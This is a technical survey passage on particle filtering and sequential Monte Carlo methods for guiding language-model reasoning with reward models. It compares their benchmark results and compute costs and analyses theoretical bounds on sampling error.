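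Feng and colleagues also compared their sampler with two searches that used the same value network and the same batches of 40. One search repeatedly copied the single highest-valued prefix, and the other kept several. Twisted SMC solved more problems than either. With exact values, always extending the best prefix would give the highest chance of success, so they attribute the searches' weaker results to errors in the learned values. Voting may also have hurt the greedier search. If all 40 responses in a batch descend from one prefix, then 240 responses amount to six independent lines of reasoning, and one bad choice can lose 40 votes.

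### Particle filtering with an existing reward model

Puri and colleagues used an existing process reward model (PRM), rather than training a value network, to resample partial solutions after each reasoning step, with a sampling temperature of 0.8. They got better results when the PRM scored the whole partial solution as one block than when it scored each step separately.

They compared this particle filter with best-of-N and with DVTS, the method that searches several independent trees. With a budget of 64 responses, the percentages solved on MATH500 were:

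| Generator | One greedy response | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

On AIME 2024, with the generators in the same order, particle filtering solved 3, 5, 7 and 7 of the 30 problems, and DVTS solved 2, 4, 5 and 6. Particle filtering solved more problems with every generator, but never by more than two.

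The best-known claim from this work is that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times better than search. Puri and colleagues illustrate the range with the two Llama models. DVTS needed 32 responses with the 1B model and 128 with the 8B model to match the accuracy particle filtering reached with 8. Each ratio compares the budgets needed to reach a single level of accuracy. It does not mean that accuracy rises 4 to 16 times as fast, and the ratio could differ at a higher accuracy.

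Puri and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B passed GPT-4o's score of 76.2 percent on MATH500 with only four particles, and that the 7B version matched o1-preview's 87.0 percent. Much of this is due to the generator. Qwen2.5-Math is specialized for mathematics, so even a single greedy response from the 7B model beat GPT-4o. The choice of PRM may also have helped particle filtering a little, since Puri and colleagues chose the PRM for the main results by comparing candidates on 100 of the 500 MATH500 problems.

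Particle Gibbs is another way to use the same budget. It runs the filter several times, carrying one finished response from each run into the next as a reference that resampling can copy but never remove. At equal budgets, it did not markedly improve results with the 1B Llama model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four runs of 16 particles each solved 87.2 percent of MATH500, one problem more than a single run with 64 particles.

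Running several separate filters of 16 particles worked better than running one large filter. With separate filters, an overrated prefix can displace only the other prefixes in its own group, as with the batches Feng and colleagues used.

### Keeping weaker particles alive

Giannone and colleagues, in their work on premature exploitation, tested whether particle filtering does better when it takes longer to narrow down to a few prefixes. Their *entropic* particle filter flattens the resampling weights early in a response if a few particles dominate. They also added *lookahead*, which generates one further step from each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score, and then discards the step.

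They ran both on AIME with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles, repeated each run five times, and returned the response with the highest PRM score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged equally over the five budgets.

| Generator and year | Best-of-N | Particle filter | Entropic | Entropic with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
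| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

The entropic version beats the ordinary filter in six rows and loses slightly in two. Using five runs reduces the noise from sampling but not the noise from having only 30 problems. For a method that solves a quarter of such problems, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

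Averages reported by Giannone and colleagues suggest that the entropic filter's advantage over the ordinary filter grows as particles are added, at least up to 32 particles, although they say that it helps most at small budgets and that its advantage fades with more particles. They also report the results weighted toward large budgets and weighted toward small ones. In all eight rows, the entropic filter's lead is bigger when large budgets get more weight. When small budgets get more weight, it falls behind the ordinary filter in four of the eight.

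This may be because flattening happens only when the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles. With two particles, that requires an effective sample size of 1, which happens only if one particle has all the weight. The entropic filter therefore hardly ever differs from the ordinary one at a budget of two, and it has more particles to preserve as the budget grows.

Given this trigger, the scores must be on a scale wider than 0 to 1, such as log-odds, for the method to have any effect. The filter exponentiates the scores to get weights, so if they were plain probabilities, no weight could be more than 2.7 times another, and the effective sample size could never fall below 79 percent of the number of particles.

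The differences were mostly small on easier benchmarks. Giannone and colleagues used random sets of 128 problems, so each problem counts for 0.8 percentage points. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 66.4 percent of problems with the entropic filter and 60.2 percent with the ordinary one, a difference of eight problems. With the 7B model, the difference was one problem.

Lookahead improved on the entropic filter in all four table rows that include it. It would not help if the scores were exact prefix values, because the value of a prefix is already the average over its next steps, and sampling one step adds noise but no information. Multiplying the two scores would also give each prefix an average weight of $V^2$ instead of $V$, which moves the sampler towards search. Lookahead can help a real PRM because the score of a longer prefix may correct a bad score for a shorter one. Its success on AIME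 is therefore further evidence that the early scores are unreliable.

Lookahead roughly doubles the work of generating and scoring while it is active. In a comparison at equal computation on AIME 2024, Giannone and colleagues found that a filter with lookahead did about as well as the entropic filter did with two to four times as many particles. Lookahead therefore takes about the same computation overall if the entropic filter needs twice as many particles, and less if it needs four times as many.

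### One problem at a time

A benchmark average can hide problems on which resampling makes results worse. If the filter collapses onto copies of one bad prefix, all the final candidates share that prefix, while best-of-32 still has 32 separate attempts to choose from. Golowich and colleagues checked for this by running SMC and best-of-32 on each problem 100 times. Both methods returned the response with the highest PRM score, so they differed only in how they produced the candidates.

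SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, and more accurate on most problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. With 100 runs, the difference between two accuracies near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test cannot show which method is better on a problem when their accuracies are close. But it does rule out that the average gain comes from a few problems while many others get much worse.

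The length of the blocks and where they ended both affected the scores. SMC resampled after blocks of 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME, because calls to the PRM were the main computational bottleneck. The PRM gave unreliable scores when a block ended in the middle of a sentence or formula, so the program cut each block back to the last full stop, line break or similar mark. Such a score depends partly on where the text stops, which an exact prefix value would already take into account.

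### Programs and agents

Code seems to suit these methods better than mathematics because a computer can run part of a program. Feng and colleagues did not use this advantage in their one small test with programs. For a task from the NumGLUE benchmark, CodeLlama-7B wrote short Python programs to compare quantities in two statements. Each line counted as a step, and a value network scored the unfinished program without running it.

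| Percent solved | 5 responses | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Vote weighted by a score for complete programs | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Twisted SMC, equal votes | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Twisted SMC, weighted votes | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

With twisted SMC, five responses per problem solved 99.0 percent of the test set, compared with 98.0 percent for 40 responses without it. This suggests that twisted SMC needs far fewer responses, but the test set had only 200 problems, so the difference is two problems. One greedily decoded program per problem already solved 94 percent.

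When a program can be run line by line, an error means that the prefix has failed, unless the program handles it. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 80 crash partway through, 19 finish with a wrong answer and one is correct. Dropping each attempt when it crashes raises the share of correct programs among those remaining from 1 to 5 percent. To separate the correct program from the other 19, the sampler also needs tests of intermediate results or a learned value function, because a prefix that runs without errors can still lead to a wrong answer.

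In work on constraints, a user-written program can replace the trained score. Puri and colleagues place *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, by Loula and colleagues (2025), in a line of work on a probabilistic programming language that uses SMC to steer or constrain generation. Tree search can also use feedback from programs. Giannone and colleagues note that it works well where exact simulation takes little compute or feedback on single steps is easy to construct, as in games and coding benchmarks, but is harder to apply to long mathematical reasoning.

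Researchers used SMC for agents before they used it for language models. As Giannone and colleagues recount, Piché and colleagues (2018) used it to plan in continuous control problems, such as those in robotics, by reweighting and resampling action sequences according to future rewards. Macfarlane and colleagues (2024) used SMC to find high-reward sequences and then trained a neural network to imitate them.

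Language-model agents raise two difficulties that plain text does not. First, copying a particle means copying everything the agent has changed, such as files or a database, which is easy in a sandbox but often impossible outside one. Second, an agent's action can have a random result, unlike adding a token to text, so conditioning on success also conditions on good luck. Suppose an agent takes a risky action, which works half the time by chance, in 90 percent of runs, and a safe action, which always works, in the rest. Of its successful runs, 82 percent begin with the risky action. An agent that chose its actions in those proportions would succeed only 59 percent of the time, even though always taking the safe action would guarantee success.

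### Counting the reward model's work

The main comparisons give each method the same number of responses, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. Puri and colleagues note that with good caching, a particle filter generates about as many tokens as the same number of independent responses. This token count excludes the PRM, which is larger than the generator in several of these experiments. A particle filter calls the PRM after every block, while best-of-N calls it once per response. In the setup of Golowich and colleagues, a MATH500 response of the maximum 2,048 tokens contains at least 32 blocks, so 32 particles can require more than 1,000 calls, compared with 32 for best-of-32.

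The cost of these calls depends on whether the PRM stores its computations for text it has already read. If it does, it processes each token once, and a particle filter does about as much work as best-of-N. If it starts from the beginning at every call and scores a response after each of $K$ equal blocks, it reads $(K+1)/2$ times as much text. Taking the work of each network as proportional to its parameters times the tokens it processes, a response then costs this much relative to one in best-of-N:

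| Calls per response | 1B generator, 7B PRM | 7B generator, 7B PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best-of-N) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 14.6 | 8.8 |

So in the worst case, the fair comparison for 32 particles with a 1B generator would be best-of-467, not best-of-32. Waiting time would differ by less than these ratios, because a network can read a whole block in parallel but has to write it one token at a time. But all the particles must wait at the end of each block until the PRM has scored them. Puri and colleagues list the delay from hosting and running a reward model as a limitation of their approach.

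One of their results still holds after this correction. With Llama-3.1-8B, DVTS needed 128 responses to match the particle filter with 8 particles. Since DVTS solved 65.7 percent of MATH500 with 64 responses, the particle filter probably solved at least that many with 8, compared with 58.6 percent for best-of-64. The particle filter therefore beat best-of-64 with an eighth of the responses, and it would keep that advantage even without stored computations unless it called the PRM more than about 30 times per response.

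The comparison with DVTS depends less on how compute is counted, because DVTS also calls the PRM throughout generation. For twisted SMC, Feng and colleagues used a value network the size of the generator and called it at most six times per response. Their method takes about as much compute as a vote weighted by scores for complete solutions if the value network stores its computations, and up to 2.3 times as much if it does not. A plain majority vote uses no second network, so with equal compute it could have had between 480 and 1,080 responses instead of 240. It is unclear whether the extra responses would have closed a gap of 5 to 8 points, but on NumGLUE the majority vote stopped improving after 10 responses.

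### Which results recur

The best-supported finding is that a particle filter beats best-of-N when both use the same number of responses and the same PRM. Puri and colleagues found this for all four of their generators, and Giannone and colleagues found it in all eight rows of the AIME table, although the smallest lead there is 0.2 points. Golowich and colleagues, a separate team, found the same result when they compared the methods problem by problem. But all three studies used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so their agreement is little evidence that the result holds for other scores. The closest thing to independent support comes from Feng and colleagues, who derived values from their own generators and chose answers by a vote among the responses.

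The advantage over search is less certain. In the tests on 128 problems, the ordinary particle filter beat beam search in four combinations of model and benchmark, lost in three and tied in one. On AIME it beat beam search in three of four comparisons. Puri and colleagues compared their filter with DVTS instead, citing earlier evidence that DVTS is stronger than beam search at budgets above 16. These results therefore do not contradict theirs, but they make it hard to claim that random resampling is generally better than keeping the highest-scoring prefixes.

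The evidence for entropic resampling and lookahead comes from one team, and four of its seven members also worked with Puri on the original particle filter. The team reports that the entropic filter beats twisted SMC on GSM8K and MATH500 without training the PRM.

Only Feng and colleagues show how much of a gain depends on the final selection, because they report the same samples with equal and with weighted votes. The comparisons by Giannone and colleagues and by Golowich and colleagues fairly use the same selection rule on both sides, but that rule picks the response with the highest PRM score, which is itself a search over the candidates. A filter can win by producing one excellent candidate among 32, even if the other 31 are poor, and can lose despite producing many correct responses if the PRM overrates a wrong one.

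### Stronger generators

Nearly all of these experiments use small open models, and o1-preview, the strongest of the larger models that Puri and colleagues used for comparison, dates from 2024. Leading systems now solve almost every problem in GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024 on the first attempt, so these benchmarks can no longer be used to compare samplers for those systems.

Particle filtering's lead over DVTS on MATH500 shrinks as the generators improve, from 6.8 and 8.7 points for the Llama models to 2.0 and 1.6 points for the Qwen models. This is partly because the Qwen models leave less room for improvement. As a share of the problems that DVTS failed to solve, the gains are still smaller for the Qwen models, at 12 and 11 percent compared with 14 and 25 percent for the Llama models.

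Models trained to reason at length are a harder test because they already explore alternatives and correct themselves within one response. Giannone and colleagues compared the two approaches on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, which can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage. They ran the particle filters without this stage.

| Percent solved without thinking | Up to 4,000 tokens | Up to 12,000 tokens |
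|---|---|---|
| One response | 6.7 | 16.6 |
| Best-of-N | 13.3 | 28.8 |
| Particle filter | 20.0 | 26.6 |
| Entropic particle filter | 18.9 | 38.9 |

With the longer limit, the ordinary filter fell behind best-of-N. Giannone and colleagues found that the ordinary filter tended to settle on short answers, while the entropic filter produced a mixture of short and much longer ones. Entropic filtering also outscored the same model with thinking turned on, which solved 35.5 percent with a single response of up to 32,000 tokens. But three particles of 12,000 tokens use more text than that, even without counting the PRM. With best-of-N, the thinking model solved 41.1 percent.

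The comparison does not include a particle filter applied to the thinking model itself. Scoring that model's reasoning would be a different task for the PRM, because long chains of reasoning often contain mistakes that the model later corrects. If the PRM's score treated each mistake as fatal, the filter would discard prefixes whose mistakes the model would have corrected.

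## Proven bounds on sampling error

A sampler's output distribution is the distribution of the response that one run returns, over all the random choices in the run. The theorems in this section bound the total variation distance between this distribution and the target in terms of the number of steps $H$, the number of particles $N$ and the error of the learned value $\hat V$. If the output distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from the success-conditioned model, for instance, a run returns an accepted response at least 90 percent of the time. A bound above 1 is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

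Most of these theorems assume that the sampler runs the real verifier at the last step. If a learned score replaces the verifier, the theorems bound only the distance from the target that the score defines.

### Why exact values do not make SMC exact

With exact values, a single response generated by the next-step rule is an exact sample from the conditioned model, whatever its length. Plain SMC instead draws its steps from the base model and corrects the proportions by resampling, which leaves an error at any finite $N$.

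Golowich and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Each step adds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a 1 makes the prefix twice as valuable as a 0 would, so each position in the target is a 1 with probability 2/3. With one particle, resampling has no effect, so SMC produces a 1 half the time. With two particles, it produces a 1 58 percent of the time, because resampling favours the 1 by two to one if the particles draw different digits but changes nothing if they draw the same digit. In general, SMC divides each particle's weight by the total weight. A heavy particle raises that total, so its share is slightly too small on average. In this example, with $N$ particles, the probability of a 1 falls short of 2/3 by about $0.148/N$ per position.

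Over $H$ positions, the expected number of 1s is too low by $0.148H/N$, while the number varies by about $0.47\sqrt H$. The two distributions differ noticeably once the shift is comparable to the variation, so $N$ must grow at least like $\sqrt H$ to keep the error small. With $N = 32$ particles, the error is about 0.02 after 20 steps and 0.38 after 10,000.

The example uses a graded reward, but a verifier leads to the same result. Suppose a check follows each digit. The check after a 0 fails half the time, the check after a 1 never fails, and the verifier accepts a response if every check passes. SMC with exact values, resampling after every digit and check, then produces too many 1s, by about $0.07/N$ per position. The error again grows like $\sqrt H/N$.

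### How errors in the values add up

A single guided pass samples exactly from the conditioned model when its value estimates are exact, but it does not correct for errors in them. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and the verifier accepts any response without a c. Suppose $\hat V$ is 10 percent too high after an a and exact otherwise. The guided pass never writes a c, so it always succeeds. But it writes an a 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50, and its distance from the conditioned model is about 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.98 after 10,000. With a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the distance grows at least like $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it nears its maximum.

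Many particles can correct such errors. The main theorem of Golowich and colleagues gives two conditions under which a limited number is enough. The first is that no single step raises the true value by more than a factor $C_{\text{act}}$:

$$V(ha) \leq C_{\text{act}}\, V(h).$$

The second concerns the learned value. Let $\sigma_t$ be the conditioned model's distribution over prefixes of $t$ steps, and let $\hat\sigma_t$ be the distribution that SMC aims at instead, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)\hat V(h)$. Their chi-square divergence must not exceed a constant:

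$$\chi^2(\sigma_t \| \hat\sigma_t) = \sum_h \frac{\sigma_t(h)^2}{\hat\sigma_t(h)} - 1 \leq C_{\chi^2}.$$

Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves this divergence unchanged. It equals 1 if, for instance, $\hat V$ is 2.4 times too high on half of the conditioned model's prefixes, 2.4 times too low on the other half, and zero on prefixes that cannot succeed. Under the two conditions,

$$\mathrm{TV} \leq \sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}.$$

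The proof starts from the estimate $\hat p$ of the success probability, whose average over runs is exactly $p$. Let $\nu(y)$ be the chance that a run returns $y$, given its final weighted particles. The argument that makes $\hat p$ unbiased also shows that $\hat p\,\nu(y)$ averages to $p\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^+(y)$. The distance between the output distribution and the target is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2p}\sum_y \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \hat p)\,\nu(y)\big]\Big| \;\leq\; \frac{\mathbb{E}|\hat p - p|}{2p}.$$

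So the sampling error is at most half the expected relative error of $\hat p$. The rest of the proof tracks the running product of the average weights, multiplied by the particles' average ratio of $V$ to $\hat V$. This quantity starts at $p$ and ends at $\hat p$. In each of the $H$ steps it changes by at most $p\sqrt{C_{\text{act}}(C_{\chi^2}+1)/N}$ on average, and summing these bounds gives the theorem.

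Earlier analyses of SMC often bounded the variance of such estimates instead. Golowich and colleagues construct a case with $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ and $C_{\chi^2} \leq 2$ in which the variance of the running estimate is at least $(2^{\lfloor H/2 \rfloor} - 2)/N$ at some step. A proof based on bounding this variance would therefore require a number of particles exponential in $H$, although the sampler needs far fewer.

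### From the bound to a number of particles

For a solution of 20 lines with $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ and $C_{\chi^2} = 1$, the bound is $\sqrt{1600/N}$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires 160,000 particles. The proof gives half this bound, but the theorem drops the factor of $\tfrac12$ from the inequality above. Restoring it reduces the requirement to 40,000 particles.

Experiments on reasoning use a few dozen particles. At $N = 32$ the bound is 7.1, or 3.5 with the factor restored, which is too loose to tell us whether those samplers come near their target. In the example with 0s and 1s, 32 particles had an actual error of 0.02 after 20 steps, while the theorem's bound is about 4. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds don't match. The upper bound falls as $1/\sqrt N$ and the lower bound as $1/N$, and the two also depend differently on $H$.

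A simpler alternative is to draw $N$ complete responses independently and return one that passes. With an exact verifier, its error is $(1-p)^N$, so an error of 0.1 takes about $2.3/p$ responses. This is more than 40,000 only if $p$ is below one in 17,000. But $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ lets the value at most double at each step, so it can rise from $p$ to 1 in 20 steps only if $p$ is at least about one in a million. For these constants, the theorem promises an improvement over independent draws only between those two limits. The theorem's main strength is how the particle count scales. Going from 20 to 40 steps quadruples the count, while the lowest possible $p$ falls to about one in a trillion.

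The number of steps in the bound depends on how often the sampler resamples. If it resampled after each of 2,000 tokens instead of each of 20 lines, with the same constants, the theorem would require 1.6 billion particles. Smaller steps can lower $C_{\text{act}}$, but never below 1, so very small steps make the guarantee worse.

A second version of the theorem tolerates occasional large errors in $\hat V$:

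$$\mathrm{TV} \leq H\sqrt{\frac{M C_{\text{act}}}{N}} + \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \Pr_{h \sim \sigma_t}\!\left[\frac{\sigma_t(h)}{\hat\sigma_t(h)} \geq M\right].$$

The user can choose any threshold $M \geq 1$. Suppose $\hat V$ wrongly gives a score of zero to 0.1 percent of the conditioned model's prefixes at every step. The chi-square divergence is then infinite and the main theorem gives no useful bound, but the mistakes add only 0.019 to the bound with threshold $M$ over 20 steps. Using more particles cannot remove this 0.019, since a prefix with a score of zero never survives.

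### Rejection inside and around SMC

SMC returns one response from every run, including runs with an unusually low $\hat p$. Golowich and colleagues add the missing weighting between runs with an outer loop that keeps a run with probability proportional to $\hat p$, up to a cap, and otherwise starts again. The error then falls exponentially with the number of runs, provided that $\hat V$ is within a factor $C_\infty$ of $V$ on every prefix. Reaching an error of $\delta$ takes on the order of $C_\infty^2 \log(1/\delta)$ runs, and each run needs on the order of $H\,C_\infty^4\,C_{\text{act}}^2$ particles, up to a logarithmic factor.

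Their other modification changes the resampling itself. To fill the next set of particles, the program picks a current particle at random, extends it with the base model, and accepts the result with probability $\hat V(ha)/(\eta\hat V(h))$. It repeats this until it has $N$ particles. The constant $\eta$ must be at least as large as the biggest single-step rise in $\hat V$. Because the particles no longer compete for shares of a total weight, the error that plain SMC makes with exact values disappears, and with $N = 1$ the method is the next-step rule. Its bound is

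$$\mathrm{TV} \leq \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sqrt{\chi^2(\sigma_t\|\hat\sigma_t)}.$$

If $\hat V$ is within about 5 percent of its true value, the chi-square divergence is about 0.0025, and the modified method guarantees an error of at most 0.1 over 20 steps with 100 particles. The stated bound for plain SMC would still require about 80,000. With the divergence of 1 used earlier, the modified method needs 40,000 particles, and each may take several draws per step.

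No adjustment of this kind can make the number of particles independent of $H$. Golowich and colleagues call a method *myopic* if it chooses the particles for each step without using scores from later steps. They prove that when $\hat V$ can be wrong by a factor of about 20, no myopic method with at most $\log H/(4\log\log H)$ particles can guarantee an error below 1/3 for all large $H$, even with $C_{\text{act}} = 2$. This bound is only 1.3 particles for a million steps, so the result matters mainly because it rules out a fixed number of particles.

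### One-step errors and exponential cost

An exact value equals the average of the values one step later, and Zhu and Lu instead measure the error of $\hat V$ by how far it departs from this rule. Their *Bellman error* is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which $\hat V(h)$ and the average of $\hat V(ha)$ over the base model's next steps $a$ agree within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ for every $h$. They also assume that $\hat V(h)$ and $\hat V(ha)$ never differ by more than a factor of $L$.

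A lower bound shows why the one-step error must shrink as responses get longer. For any sampler that can only draw next steps and query scores, there are problems on which an error of at most 1/3 takes a number of operations of order

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2H/3}.$$

In the proof, the likely responses are hidden among exponentially many paths, and the sampler has to search for them. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression is 3.6 for 20 steps and about 330,000 for 200 steps. With $\varepsilon = 1/H$, it stays below 2 for any length. If the ratio bound is the only limit on the one-step error, the required computation is of order $L^{2H/3}$.

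Plain SMC comes with a guarantee of the same general form. It reaches an error of $\delta$ if

$$N \geq \frac{L^6\, H\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(H-1)}}{2\delta}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/H$, the exponential factor is bounded and the total work is polynomial, of order $L^6H^2/\delta$. Zhu and Lu describe the upper and lower bounds as matching up to constants in the exponent, but the constant is $6$ in the upper bound and $2/3$ in the lower. At 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this makes the exponential factor 260 in the upper bound and 1.9 in the lower. With $L = 2$, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 then takes about 1.7 million particles under the upper bound.

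With exact values, the same formula gives 6,400 particles, compared with 80,000 from the main theorem of Golowich and colleagues, because the error falls as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. The lower count depends on the stronger assumptions.

The lower bound is consistent with the SMC theorem of Golowich and colleagues, under which polynomially many particles suffice even if $\hat V$ is wrong by a constant factor. The hard problems behind the lower bound depend on one-step errors accumulating. An error of 10 percent per step allows $\hat V$ to be wrong by a factor of 190 million after 200 steps. These problems cannot arise if $\hat V$ stays within a constant factor of $V$ throughout.

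Zhu and Lu also prove that a single guided pass has an error of at most $2H\varepsilon$, and they show how to remove the error with a Metropolis–Hastings correction. At each step, the program draws $M$ candidates from the base model, picks one in proportion to $\hat V$, and records the average score $\bar Z_t$ of all $M$. Write $h_t$ for the chosen prefix after $t$ steps. A finished response gets the ratio

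$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\bar Z_t}{\hat V(h_{t-1})},$$

with the real verdict as the score at the last step. The program then generates another response from scratch and switches to it with probability $\min(1, R_{\text{new}}/R_{\text{old}})$. If $\hat V$ is exact and $M$ is large, every $R$ is close to 1 and the program nearly always switches. If $\hat V$ has led a response along a path whose continuations turned out worse than promised, $R$ is low and the program tends to keep the old one.

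Estimating each average to within a relative error of $1/H$ keeps the product of $H$ ratios bounded and requires $M$ of order $H^2$. One response then takes about $H^3$ draws. The number of responses grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, so this method eventually needs fewer draws than plain SMC when the user wants a very small error. The guarantee can fail, but the user can make the probability of failure small with only a logarithmic increase in computation.

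### Backtracking

The algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, called VGB, uses later scores to undo earlier choices. It treats all prefixes as nodes of a tree and moves among them at random. From a prefix $h$, it steps back to the previous prefix with weight $\hat V(h)$ and forward to $ha$ with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\hat V(ha)$. It stays where it is half the time to ensure convergence.

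This works because multiplying the weights at each prefix by its base probability gives the connection between $h$ and $ha$ the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(ha)\hat V(ha)$, in both directions. In the long run, a walk with symmetric weights visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete response $y$ has only one connection, back to its last prefix, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)v(y)$. The walk therefore visits complete responses in exactly the conditioned model's proportions, and errors in $\hat V$ at unfinished prefixes affect only how long this takes.

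If $\hat V$ is always within a factor $C_\infty$ of $V$, the walk needs about $H^2 C_\infty^4$ moves to come close to these proportions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. It may stop at an unfinished prefix, and its chance of stopping at a complete response is only guaranteed to be at least $1/(8C_\infty H)$, so the program may have to run it many times. These repeated runs raise the total to order $H^3$, which a known modification reduces to $H^2$. SMC with the outer loop needs a comparable amount of computation under the same assumption. But SMC can extend all its particles at once and finish a run in $H$ rounds, while VGB must make its moves one after another.

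A second theorem about VGB requires $\hat V$ to be accurate only on average over the conditioned model's prefixes, but its guarantee is much weaker. It shows that VGB gives most responses from the conditioned model at least a certain fraction of their correct probability. When $H = 20$ and the average error factor is 2, that fraction is one in 38,400 for 90 percent of responses. This is enough if one can draw and verify many samples, but it does not make the sampler accurate. Golowich and colleagues note that SMC, with bounded $C_{\text{act}}$, achieves a small total variation distance under the same average condition.

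It matters which prefixes the error in $\hat V$ is averaged over. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful sample if $\hat V$ is only known to have a small average relative error over the *base model's* prefixes, or a small absolute error. Value networks are trained to minimize errors close to these, so a low training loss does not establish the theorems' assumptions.

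### Finding one response without good values

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study the easier task of finding one acceptable string that the model can produce. Their *process verifier* returns 1 if a prefix can still be completed successfully and 0 otherwise, so it shows whether $V$ is positive but not how large it is.

They prove that even this easier task can be exponentially hard without such a guide. In one construction, the model generates $D - 1$ random bits and then a last bit. The task is to produce a string with an even number of 1s, but the last bit always makes the number odd unless the preceding bits match one secret sequence. Querying the model on other sequences does not reveal the secret, so a search needs on the order of $2^{D-1}$ calls. A second construction encodes the knapsack problem of finding a set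 of weights with a given total. The model is a series of coin flips and checking a string is easy, but finding a correct one is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast program can supply the process verifier in every such case. The theorems about SMC and backtracking take $\hat V$ as given and do not count the computation needed to obtain it.

A perfect process verifier can greatly reduce the number of model calls needed to sample an acceptable string. Suppose the only acceptable string is $D$ zeros and the model flips a fair coin for each bit. Generating complete strings until one is accepted takes $2^D D$ calls on average, which is about 21 million for $D = 20$. Checking each bit as it is generated, and resampling it if it is wrong, takes an average of $2D$ calls, or 40.

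This method does not generally sample from the conditioned model. Botta and colleagues give a counterexample in which every string with at least one zero is acceptable. For $D = 2$, the method returns "10" half the time instead of a third of the time, an error of 1/6. The error in this family of examples shrinks to about one in a million by $D = 20$, but it can be large in other cases. In the earlier case of branches with values 0.1 and 0.9, using only the fact that both values are positive leaves an error of at least 0.4.

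### Which theorems survive a 0/1 verifier

With a binary verdict, many prefixes are *dead ends*, where $V = 0$. The coverage condition of Golowich and colleagues allows dead ends because it limits only how much the value can rise. Their proof divides by $\hat V$ only at prefixes that survived resampling, so it never divides by zero. If every particle fails, $\hat p$ is zero and the bound holds whatever the sampler returns.

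Sudden progress makes the bound much larger. If one decisive step lifts the value from 0.01 to 1, $C_{\text{act}}$ is at least 100, and the number of particles in the worked example rises from 160,000 to 8 million. When the values are exact, the proof uses only the average factor by which each step raises the value under the conditioned model, which gives a finer bound. Suppose the value stays at 0.01 through 19 of the 20 steps and jumps to 1 or falls to 0 at the remaining one. The theorem's bound is then 4 million particles and the finer bound is 84,000, but only 230 are needed to bring the chance that every particle fails below 0.1.

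Learned values usually give some dead ends a positive score. The chi-square divergence stays finite. For example, it is 9 if nine tenths of the prefixes at some step are dead ends, the rest are equally valuable, and $\hat V$ gives every prefix the same score. No uniform factor $C_\infty$ exists, however, because the ratio of $\hat V$ to $V$ is infinite at those dead ends. The average condition for VGB is too weak because it averages over the conditioned model's prefixes, which never include dead ends. It would allow a dead end to have a score so large that it traps the walk. For a 0/1 verifier, the condition must also limit the average of $\hat V$ over the base model's prefixes.

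The two-sided ratio bound $L$ fails if a prefix with a positive score can lead to a rejected response. The usual fix is to give rejected responses a weight of $e^{-1/\beta}$ instead of zero, which changes the target to the optimal policy at KL strength $\beta$.

| Method | Condition on the values | Steps generated for an error of $\delta$, apart from constants and logarithms | With a 0/1 verifier |
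|---|---|---|---|
| SMC, Golowich and colleagues | Bounded $C_{\text{act}}$ and $C_{\chi^2}$ | $C_{\text{act}}(C_{\chi^2}+1)H^3/\delta^2$ | Holds |
| SMC with an outer loop | Bounded $C_{\text{act}}$ and $C_\infty$ | $C_{\text{act}}^2 C_\infty^6 H^2$ | Needs $\hat V = 0$ on all dead ends, or a softened reward |
| SMC with rejection at each step | Bounded $\eta$ and $C_{\chi^2}$ | $\eta\, C_{\chi^2} H^3/\delta^2$ | Holds if the program gives up when all particles are dead ends |
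| SMC, Zhu and Lu | Bounded $L$, $\varepsilon$ of order $1/H$ | $L^6H^2/\delta$ | Needs a softened reward |
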